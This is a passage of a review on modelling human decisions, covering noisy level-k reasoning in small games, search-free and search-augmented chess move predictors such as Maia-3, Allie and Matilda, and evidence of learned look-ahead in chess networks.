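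P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × [EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where η is the player's precision. At an η of zero the player guesses, and as η grows the player picks the better action more and more reliably.

Suppose utility equals the payoff and η is 0.2. D is worth 10 more than C to the level-1 column player, who therefore chooses D with probability 0.88. A level-2 row player who expects this values A at 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 40, or about 13.6, and B at 20. The formula then gives A a probability of 0.22. If the row player's own precision is only 0.05, perhaps because the game is confusing, the probability of A rises to 0.42, even with the same beliefs about the opponent.

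### Reasoning and noise in 2,416 games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, tested such models on a much larger set of games than earlier researchers had used. They generated 1,208 two-by-two games with payoffs from 1 to 50 points and had people play both sides, giving 2,416 decision problems. Of the 4,900 people they recruited online, 4,673 finished, playing 20 games each for a total of 93,460 decisions. Participants met a new opponent in every game and got no feedback until the end, so the data record how people play a game the first time they see it.

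The researchers also trained a neural network to predict choice rates directly from the payoffs. The table gives each model's completeness, with random guessing as the baseline and the network's accuracy as the upper limit. BEAST-GB's scores have a different upper limit, so they can't be compared with the scores in the table.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with the same noise in every game | 82% |
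| Level 2, with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with levels and noise that vary by game | 97% |

All the models except equilibrium also allow for risk aversion. Equilibrium's low score is probably due in part to all-or-nothing forecasts, because every game had at least one equilibrium in which both players choose one action with certainty.

In the models whose noise varies by game, a small neural network takes the payoffs as input and sets the player's own precision and the precision the player expects of the opponent. The rest of the calculation follows the level-2 steps above. In the mixture model, a network also sets the proportions of players at each level, so the depth of reasoning can differ between games, but this added only one percentage point. The largest difference between games was in how reliably people picked the better action given their beliefs.

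The player's own precision mattered more than the precision expected of the opponent. It averaged 9.28, against 1.09 for the opponent, so the model's players expect others to be much more erratic than they are themselves. (These values are on a different scale from the example, because the model transforms payoffs to allow for risk aversion.)

To find out what makes a game hard, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that predicted low precision. These included the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the equilibrium, the difficulty of weighing one action's advantages against the other's, the size and spread of the payoffs, and inequality between the players. They combined the features into a complexity index.

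The index also predicted measures not used to build it. In a follow-up experiment, 1,008 new participants played games from a new set of 500 and rated how certain they were that they had chosen well. On more complex games, people took longer, felt less certain, and responded less to differences in expected payoff. The index correlated modestly with response time (0.23) and uncertainty (0.24).

The level-2 model does very little optimization. It calculates the opponent's expected utility for each of two actions, assuming that the player chooses at random, and converts the difference into a probability. It then does the same for the player, using that probability as the player's belief about the opponent's choice. Both steps are noisy best responses, and the model doesn't search for strategies that are consistent with each other. The network that sets the noise adds one pass through its layers.

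In games this small, leaving out the equilibrium calculation saves almost no computation, because checking four cells is enough to find any pure-strategy equilibrium. Noisy level-2 reasoning predicted better because it was closer to what people did. Finding an equilibrium can take far more work in larger games, but people may also reason differently in them, which these experiments didn't test.

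## Predicting human chess moves without search, 2020 to 2026

Leaving out planning saves far more computation in chess than in two-by-two games. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so following every line for two moves by each side means examining some 810,000 sequences. Players can't examine that many, but they do look ahead along a few lines, and van Opheusden and colleagues found in 2023 that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. Chess is a harder test than lotteries for a predictor without search because the predictor leaves out this planning.

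Chess also supplies plenty of data. People played over a billion games online in 2019, and the free site Lichess publishes its games with every move, the clock times and both players' ratings. A player's rating goes up with wins and down with losses, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time. The average rating on Lichess is about 1525, and one player in ten is above 2000.

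### The first Maia

The chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). The search tries the most probable moves first, uses the value to judge the positions they lead to, and returns most often to the moves that turn out well. The program then plays the move the search visited most. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source version of the same design.

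McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, turned this design into Maia, a predictor of human moves. They trained it on human games from Lichess instead of games the program played against itself, so the policy learned which move a person would play. They also removed the search, leaving a policy network that maps a position to move probabilities in one pass.

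They trained nine of these networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. To test them, they drew 10,000 new games from each band, or about 500,000 positions per band. They left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. (A half-move is one move by one player.)

For comparison, they tested eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training and 15 versions of Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, each limited to searching a different number of half-moves ahead. The table shows some of the results. Leela's ratings come from an internal scale and don't correspond to Lichess ratings.

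| Predictor | Highest move-matching accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100s | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500s | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900s | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

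For players rated between 1100 and 1900, every Maia network predicted moves better than every engine. Each network was most accurate for players near the rating it had trained on, and its accuracy declined smoothly for players rated higher or lower. The engines' accuracy had no such peak. Leela 2700, for example, matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

### Why stronger play did not give better forecasts

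Dennett's method of predicting that a player will make the best move doesn't work well on people. Stockfish matched at most 41% of human players' moves. Deepening its search from one half-move to five made it a stronger player but a worse predictor. It predicted almost equally well at depths 11, 13 and 15, although its playing strength differs considerably between those depths.

Weakening Stockfish didn't make it better at predicting human moves either. For players at almost every level, one of the strongest versions predicted best, probably because a shallow engine's mistakes differ from a person's. A beginner might overlook a bishop on the far side of the board. An engine searching five half-moves ahead finds every tactic within that range, including many that a beginner would miss, but nothing just beyond it.

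Playing strength doesn't determine which of several good moves a person will choose. Leela 3200 and Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move only 47% of the time. The Maia networks chose the same move 65% to 79% of the time, even though they were trained on games by players of very different levels. Maia also predicted bad moves, including blunders, better than Leela did, and its lead was about as large in positions with one good move as in positions with several.

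McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then added a small search back to Maia. With ten rollouts (ten passes through the search tree), Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more rollouts made no further difference. The search favoured moves that led to winning positions, so it probably made Maia predict stronger moves than the players made. A search designed around human play might do better, and later methods such as KL-regularized search and Allie's search did improve accuracy slightly.

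### Maia-2: one network for every level

Nine separate networks can give an incoherent picture of how people improve, for example by predicting that players rated 1300 find the right move in a position, players rated 1400 blunder, and players rated 1500 find the right move. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input, since people may play differently against a stronger opponent.

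The team grouped ratings into bands and trained the network to learn a separate list of numbers for each band. These numbers influence which features of the position the network uses. Games between players of very different strengths are rare, so the team sampled them more often in training. The team also trained the network to predict related facts, such as which moves were legal and which piece the player moved.

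Maia-2 takes only the current position as input, while the first Maia also took the previous 12 half-moves. Tang and colleagues thought that this history had little effect, and dropping it made training faster and let the model handle puzzles that come without a move history.

On the team's own test set of rapid games (typically 10 to 20 minutes per player), Maia-2's accuracy in predicting human moves averaged 53.3% across three skill groups. The best single network from the first Maia averaged 51.4%, the best Leela 44.5% and the best Stockfish 40.4%. Maia-2 was also more coherent: the probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of randomly sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

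### Maia-3 and the 2026 results

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A language model splits text into small units called tokens, and components called attention heads pass information between them. Maia-3 uses the 64 squares of the board as its tokens. For each square, the input records which piece, if any, is there now and which was there in each of the seven previous positions.

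Maia-3 adjusts its attention to the geometry of each position. In ordinary text, nearby words tend to matter most to each other, but a rook in one corner of a chessboard can attack a piece in another. In one example, part of the calculation for a white rook picks out important pieces and another part picks out squares a rook's move away. Together they identify a black knight that the rook can attack. For the smallest version of Maia-3, adjusting attention in this way added about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy over simpler ways of encoding position.

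Maia-3 represents a player's rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. For a player rated 1500, the blend is 70% of the first and 30% of the second. The network takes the board and both players' blends as input and returns a score for every combination of starting square and destination, with extra scores for pawn promotions.

The team trained it on Lichess blitz games (roughly 3 to 8 minutes per player) from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels were about equally common. The test set comes from the developers of Allie, a transformer that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. It contains 884,049 positions from 2022 blitz games, excluding the first ten moves of each game and all moves played after either player's clock fell below 30 seconds. None of the models in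 the table uses search.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Maia-3, medium version | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Allie, policy network only | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, small version | 55.4% | 5 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| First Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million in total |

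Allie scores 55.9% with search, which is lower than Maia-3's score without it. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, beat both earlier Maia models, but unlike Maia-2, it had access to the game's previous moves.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Maia-2, which was trained on rapid games but tested here on blitz. Its lead over the first Maia shrinks from nearly two points on its own test set to 0.4 here. Monroe and colleagues also list the first Maia as using no history, although the 2020 networks did use it, so the score may understate what they can do.

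### What the earlier moves add

The current chess position contains everything an ideal player needs to find the best move, apart from the history needed to apply a few rules, such as those on castling and repetition. A predictor that worked by finding the best move would therefore gain almost nothing from knowing the earlier moves.

Models that predict human moves are more accurate when they also see earlier positions. The small version of Maia-3 predicted 54.0% of moves correctly from the current position alone and 55.4% with seven earlier positions. Going back 31 positions didn't improve accuracy further. The first Maia had gained about three percentage points from history. Earlier moves can reveal a plan the player is following or a weakness in their play. The benefit was largest for low-rated players.

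History explains only part of Maia-3's lead over Maia-2. Without it, the small Maia-3 was still two points ahead with less than a quarter of Maia-2's parameters, so the rest of the lead must come from the network's design and training.

### How close 57% is to the ceiling

A score of 57% is far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing at random among 30 legal moves. A perfect score is out of reach because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. The small version of Maia-3 has an average NLL of 1.387, equivalent to giving the move actually played a probability of 25% each time. A uniform guess over 30 moves would have an NLL of 3.4.

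Maia-3 has 16 times as many parameters as its small version but is only 1.7 percentage points more accurate. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy for low and intermediate players levels off at around 50%, because their play is simple enough to model but inconsistent. They think there is more room for improvement with strong players, whose moves are more consistent but harder to work out. A larger network improved accuracy several times more for strong play than for weak play, and Maia-3 beat earlier search-free models by up to five percentage points at very high ratings.

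Nobody has measured this ceiling directly. Researchers can give the same lottery to many people and observe the choice rate, but after the opening most chess positions occur only once. Accuracy might also plateau across several network sizes because all the networks lack useful information, such as the game's history, which made weak players easier to predict, or knowledge of the individual player. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on adding search, recounts that fine-tuning the first Maia on one person's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, though it took at least 5,000 games. So 57% may be close to the ceiling for a model given only the ratings and recent positions, but the ceiling is higher for a model given more information about the player.

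The overall score is also a poor measure of how well Maia-3 predicts the very best players, because the test set has only 205 positions from players rated above 2850. On a larger set with more games at very low and very high ratings, Maia-3's accuracy dropped for players rated above 2600. Monroe and colleagues don't know whether these players are harder to predict in general or only harder for Maia-3.

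### Cheaper predictors

Some predictors use recent moves instead of the board position. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) used n-gram models, a simple technique from language processing that counts which words have followed the same few words before. Its models predicted each move from the last four half-moves. If players castled in 60 of 100 games with the same last four half-moves, such a model gives castling a probability of about 60%. The team trained one model for each of seven rating levels on an ordinary desktop computer, with 0.5 to 3 million games per level.

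These models have no built-in rules of chess and can predict illegal moves. They are most accurate in the opening, where many games follow the same path, and least accurate around the 50th half-move. Picking the model that best predicted a game's first 16 half-moves identified the players' level 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Using that model's forecast was up to 6.6% more accurate than using the forecast of whichever of the seven models was most confident.

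Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) returned to expert knowledge in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*. They took opening principles from a chess textbook, such as controlling the centre and castling early, and wrote short programs to track a player's progress on each. Simple machine-learning methods then predicted the next move from this progress. They report a 25% improvement over Maia, but only for intermediate players in the opening. They also labelled candidate moves as played or not played and balanced the two groups, so the result isn't comparable with the scores in the 2026 table.

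### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Maia-3 is search-free in the sense that no program outside the network tries out moves. The network might have learned to do something similar within its layers. If so, its success would be weaker evidence that human moves can be predicted without planning.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess without search. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its network should represent the rook's move before White has moved the knight.

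They ran three kinds of test:

1. **Swapping information.** They changed a small detail of the board that altered the best move, ran the network on both boards, and copied its internal state for one square from the altered run into the original. If this lowers the probability of the correct move, that square held information the network was using. At layer 10, swapping the square of the player's next move but one (h4 in the example) typically took a probability of 50% down to 13%. Swapping the most influential of the other squares took it down to only about 37%.
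2. **Cutting a connection.** One attention head often carries information from that future square to the square of the first move. Setting this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, took a probability of 50% down to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
3. **Reading out the future move.** They trained a simple model to predict the player's second move from Leela's internal state. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a network with random weights.

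This is good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues selected hard puzzles that Leela solved, each with one clear best line. Jenner explained in a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, *38.3*) that if the opponent had two good replies, the researchers wouldn't know which future move to look for. They therefore didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives, which is a large part of search.

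Cruz (2025) studied that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves of a line, although the seventh was hard to read out and seemed close to the network's limit. The effects varied widely with the type of position.

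Even if all these measurements are correct, the network may not look ahead in the usual sense. A forum post, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, argues that a network could learn the knight sacrifice as one large pattern. At first it would suggest the sacrifice whenever the king and rook stood on the right squares. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as an enemy knight guarding h4. The network would also represent the later moves, because they are part of the pattern. Look-ahead is a procedure that works on any position, so the two accounts' predictions should differ most on unfamiliar combinations, which these experiments didn't isolate.

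A network that looks ahead may still not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. The later layers had replaced the solution, usually a sacrifice or another forcing move, with a quieter move. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

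### What changes inside Maia-3 as the rating rises

All of this evidence comes from Leela, which learned its policy from the results of a search. Maia-3 learned from human moves, which reflect whatever looking ahead the players did, so it could also have learned to look ahead, especially when predicting strong players.

The closest thing to a test is a September 2026 study, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026). Litman kept the weights of the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 fixed and changed only the rating it received, from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. At each rating, Litman switched off the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. The average layer of the heads, weighted by these changes, shows how deep in the network the most influential heads are.

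Suppose only two heads matter. Switching off the one in layer 2 changes the move's score by 0.6, and switching off the one in layer 6 changes it by 0.2. The average layer, weighted by effect, is (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 3. If the second head's effect rises to 0.6 at a higher rating, the average moves to layer 4, even though the first head's effect is unchanged.

Litman began with forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount across this range, while some later heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks.

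The experiment shows that a higher rating makes Maia-3 rely more on its later layers. It doesn't support the conclusion that the network looks further ahead when it predicts stronger players, as those players do themselves. A layer doesn't correspond to a move, and the average also shifted by 0.2 to 0.3 layers for blunders that simply lose a piece. If looking further ahead caused the shift, it should have been larger for longer combinations. Relative to the best other move in the same position, the shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping margins of error.

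In an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), Litman reported that a head in Maia-3 that had looked like a fork detector mainly lowers the scores of pointless knight moves.

Monroe and colleagues examined a sample of Maia-3's internal features, including ones for pinned pieces, kings in danger of checkmate, and squares from which a knight could give check. These features describe the current board or the next move, not a sequence of moves and replies. So researchers have shown look-ahead in an engine's network, but not yet in one that predicts human moves. Maia-3 treats squares as tokens, as the engine's network does, so researchers could apply Jenner's tests to it.

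### Learned computation and search at run time

A network can also rely on planning done before it sees the position it has to judge. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish made 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to reproduce the estimates without searching.

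The transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorizing positions can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The system scores each legal move separately, so it needs about 30 passes per position. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning easily, so when its top five moves all looked like near-certain wins, the team let Stockfish choose among them. Monroe and colleagues later trained a Leela network that was slightly stronger in their tournament and needed only one pass per position.

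A network trained this way has learned from the results of many searches, and it uses the same amount of computation for every position, easy or hard. The small Maia-3 needs about 276 million arithmetic operations per prediction. Training takes far more computation, and for the largest version it took about a week on eight specialized processors.

A run-time search starts over at each position. It takes more computation the further it goes, but it can correct the network's initial choice of move. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran among chess programs, Leela's policy network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move, so any look-ahead inside the network did not make up for the lack of search.

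The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, so it can't follow arbitrarily long lines of play as a search can when given enough time. Maia-3 uses the same eight layers for a simple recapture as for a position that a grandmaster would study for half an hour.

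## When adding search improves the prediction, 2020 to 2026

Maia-3 predicts every move in a single pass, even when the player had to calculate a long line to find it. Some other predictors search, either by imitating people's limited planning or by running a strong engine and using its results as evidence about what a person will play.

### Inferring a goal from a half-finished plan

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that infers someone's goal from their actions. One test is a maze with locked doors, keys and three coloured gems. Each key opens only one door, so someone who uses a key too early may never reach the gem they wanted.

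The model assumes that a person plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

1. The person has a goal, such as the blue gem.
2. They start planning with a random search budget, which is the number of states they will examine before they stop.
3. They search for a route until they find one or the budget runs out, and settle on a partial plan that leads to a promising state.
4. They follow this plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, then return to step 2.

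The budget follows a negative binomial distribution, as if the planner tossed a biased coin for each state and stopped at the second tails. In most of the tests, the coin had a 95% chance of heads. This gives an average budget of 38 states, but the number varies a lot between plans.

The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard route-finding method. Each state gets a score *f*, the distance travelled to reach it plus the estimated distance still to go. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next, but this planner picks a state with probability proportional to e^(−*f*/γ), where γ sets the amount of noise. If γ is 0.5, a state is about seven times less likely to be picked than one whose score is one step lower.

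To infer the goal, the program runs a set of simulated planners with different goals and gives more weight to those whose plans match what the person does. Suppose 60% of the planners seeking the blue gem walk past the door that leads to the red gem, but only 5% of those seeking the red gem do. If the two goals were equally likely at first, seeing the person do this raises the probability of the blue gem to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. Because the simulated planners can be short-sighted, the program can still infer the right goal when someone wastes a key and fails.

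Eight people watched ten recorded runs through the maze and judged which gem the agent wanted. The planning model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their judgments. A version of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent knows the best route but sometimes takes a random wrong step, had a correlation of 0.51. It also required more computation, visiting an average of 10,000 states per run in this maze, compared with about 2,100 for the planning model.

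A planning model may carry over to new goals and layouts because it takes the goal and the map as inputs. If someone moves the blue gem, the same program plans a route to the new location, whereas a network trained on records of earlier walks has to generalize from them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the same planning method in four settings, including stacking lettered blocks to spell words and attacking computer servers.

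The method requires someone to write down the rules of the setting and list the possible goals. The tests measured how well the model inferred goals, not how well it predicted the next action, although each simulated plan includes a next action. Most of the test runs came from simulated agents. On runs by five real people, the model's top guess about the goal three-quarters of the way through was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks.

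A model like this also needs to plan the right number of steps ahead. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first plans in gem-collecting puzzles with planners that looked between one and eight steps ahead. The planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle matched people best, so a predictor with a fixed depth would have been wrong for most of the puzzles.

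### Search depth and expertise in four-in-a-row

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, applied a planning model to individual moves. They used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 10^16 possible unfinished positions.

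The model scores a position by counting patterns that could lead to a win and adding up their weights. It then searches from the most promising moves. Suppose Black has two candidate moves that score 2.3 and 1.8. The model looks at White's replies to the first and finds one that lowers its value to 0.3. The second move now scores higher, so the model examines it next. The model also drops unpromising moves from the search, adds random noise to its scores, and overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive player might.

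The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 40 people, using an average of 137 moves per person. It predicted 40.8% of the moves held back for testing. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that predicting people well required the search, the pattern scores and the lapses of attention. The size of the model's search also helped predict how long people took over a move, and the squares it searched resembled the ones people looked at.

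Thirty people then played five sessions each. Their playing strength rose by about 90 rating points, and the fitted search depth rose too. The researchers attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns. Depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

The trend is more reliable than the estimated search depths. The model fits people best when it looks four to six moves ahead, which is further than people say they look. It often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. In another experiment, people with more time per move had deeper estimated searches but played no better.

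Psychologists have long debated whether experts rely on recognizing patterns or on looking ahead, as Gobet and Waters (2023) note in *Searching for answers*, a commentary on this work. The two may be connected, since stronger players were also better at reconstructing the model's patterns from memory, and recognizing patterns faster would leave more time to search.

Beginners seem to search much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants, and asked 238 people to judge how each would turn out. Their model simulates about six games in which both players look only one move ahead, choosing moves that advance their own goal or block the opponent's. It explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, about as much as the noise in the judgements allows.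 A model that searched about five moves deep and evaluated positions more skilfully explained 65%, and Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, explained 60%. These were judgements about whole games, but the one-move model also generally matched how beginners played.

### A network that exposed the search model's mistakes

Four-in-a-row also shows that a network that doesn't plan can predict people's moves better than a planning model. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained networks on most of 10.9 million games from the mobile app. The networks map the board directly to a probability for each square. The researchers made the networks larger until accuracy stopped improving, then compared the best one with the search model on games held out from both.

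| Predictor | Move-matching accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Search model | 34.9% | 2.17 |
| Network without search | 41.7% | 1.87 |

The search model is less accurate here than in the laboratory, partly because the researchers used one set of parameters for all 1.2 million users instead of fitting the model to each person.

The researchers then used the network to find what the search model was missing. Comparing the model directly with people's moves hadn't helped much, because most positions occurred only once and many of the model's largest errors were on moves that nobody could have predicted. A move that the network predicted well and the search model didn't was probably part of a pattern that the search model had missed.

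In one group of these positions, the opponent was about to win and most people blocked. The search model often attacked somewhere else. It gave its own attacking moves such high scores that it dropped the blocking move before it had searched the opponent's winning reply, which was only one move ahead.

Kuperwajs and colleagues fixed this by giving extra weight to immediate threats. This change and a small correction for people's habit of opening in the corners together lowered the NLL by 0.03, a tenth of the gap to the network. A third change, inspired by people's interest in rows that can no longer win, brought no further improvement.

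The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the two predictors differ in almost every other way too. The search model has a handful of parameters and a simple way of scoring positions, while the network could learn patterns from millions of games. To test whether search improves the prediction, researchers have to add it to a good network and change nothing else.

### Keeping a search close to human play

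Adding search to the first Maia had made its forecasts worse, probably by pulling them towards moves that were too strong. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, limited how far the search could pull. They start from a policy τ, which imitates people, and look for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(*a*) · Q(*a*) − λ · Σ π(*a*) · ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)).

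Q(*a*) is the value the search assigns to move *a*, so the first sum is the average value of the chosen moves. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human play. The best policy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(*a*) · e^(Q(*a*)/λ).

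Suppose the imitating policy gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, and the search estimates their values at 0.50 and 0.60. With a λ of 1, move B's probability rises only to 42%. It rises to 52% with a λ of 0.2, and to 83% with a λ of 0.05.

Jacob and colleagues used this formula for Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. For chess and Go, they used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which approximately maximizes a similar formula with π and τ swapped in the penalty. They tried five values of the search setting that corresponds to λ, with 50 simulated lines per move. The table shows move-matching accuracy.

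| Policy and the players it predicts | No search | Best setting | Weakest pull towards human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, chess players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia, chess players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, chess players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Network trained on professional Go | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The same search can therefore improve or worsen the prediction, depending on how much weight its values get. The gain was larger for stronger players, and the best setting for players rated 1900 was also looser than for any other group. The gain for players rated 1100 was close to the margin of error, which is about 0.1 points for each score.

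Search also made the policies play better. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against the version without it and still predicted people's choices more accurately. Policies that only imitate strong players tend to be weaker than those players, so a moderate amount of search brought them closer to people in both strength and choices.

### Allie: few different moves, much stronger play

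Allie, the transformer that reads a game as a sequence of moves, searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, with an average of 50 simulated lines. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict the next move, the result of the game, and how long the player would think. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual ones.

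Allie correctly predicts 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% when the amount of search is matched to human thinking time. Spreading the same amount of search evenly over all positions also gives 55.9%, so the matching didn't improve accuracy overall. The benefit appeared among players rated about 2300 and above, who are a small part of the test set.

The effect on playing strength was much larger. Allie played several thousand blitz games against people on Lichess, with the network set to imitate a player of the opponent's rating. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed like a 2136 player without search, a 2318 player with search spread evenly, and a 2528 player with the variable search.

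A small change in accuracy can have this effect because a single move can decide a game. Avoiding one blunder in a 40-move game changes only 2.5% of a player's moves, but it may change the result. An average over all moves counts that blunder the same as a routine recapture, so it can hide a serious fault in a model of strong players.

### Matilda: an engine's scores as evidence

In both of these methods, the search relies on values that a network learned from human games. Jason Carlson's *Matilda* uses a much stronger search but doesn't let it choose the move. It works in four steps:

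1. Maia-3, whose weights stay fixed, gives every legal move a probability, and Matilda takes the top 16. Even for players rated above 3000, these include the move actually played 99.7% of the time.
2. Stockfish searches the 16 moves to a depth of 14 half-moves, or for ten seconds, and scores each one.
3. A small network takes Maia-3's score for each move together with Stockfish's score, the move's rank, and how much worse it is than the best of the 16. It returns an adjustment for each move.
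4. Matilda adds the adjustments to Maia-3's scores and converts the results back into probabilities.

Suppose Maia-3 gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Stockfish finds that the first move loses a piece, and the small network returns adjustments of −1, +0.5 and 0, which multiply the probabilities by 0.37, 1.65 and 1. Rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 21%, 56% and 23%.

The network learns the adjustments from people's moves, so it can learn to give no weight to Stockfish's output where people's moves don't follow it. All the adjustments start at zero, so before training Matilda's forecasts are identical to Maia-3's.

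Computer accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up 76% to 98% of the raw data from players rated above 3000. Carlson removed them because an engine's scores would help predict other engines' moves, but undetected cheats may remain in the data.

On new games by the remaining players, Matilda's NLL was 21.9% lower than Maia-3's for ratings above 3000, and its accuracy was 68.2% against 61.1%. Part of this gain comes from the choice of test games rather than from chess calculation, because Maia-3 was trained only on blitz and the test also included slower rapid games. On blitz alone, Matilda's NLL was 18.5% lower.

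To measure what the engine contributes, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions of the network on the same data, in the same order and from the same random starting point. One received Stockfish's scores and the other received none. A third version received scores from Leela, which searches differently. The table shows how much each set of scores lowered the NLL compared with the version that had none.

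| Player's rating | Gain from Stockfish's scores | Gain from Leela's scores | Positions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 35,528 |
| 2900–3000 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10,018 |
| Above 3000 | 9.6% | 6.6% | 3,881 |

The version without engine scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so the extra training on strong players' games explains little of the gain. These percentages are not shares of Matilda's 21.9%, because the full model trained on much more data.

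Maia-3's NLL above 3000 is about 1.17, equivalent to giving the move played a probability of 31% each time. Reducing the NLL by 9.6% would raise that probability to about 35%, which is a useful improvement, but most of the forecast still comes from the policy network.

### Calculation or memory

The engine scores improved the prediction when players chose Stockfish's top move, which they did in about half of the positions. The largest gain, 41%, came when players chose that move and the move Maia-3 rated most likely was at least a pawn worse. When players chose any move other than Stockfish's top move, the scores made the prediction about 4% worse. Some of this pattern is inevitable, since any model that shifts probability towards the engine's move will do better when people play it and worse when they don't. Across all positions, the gain was 3.4%.

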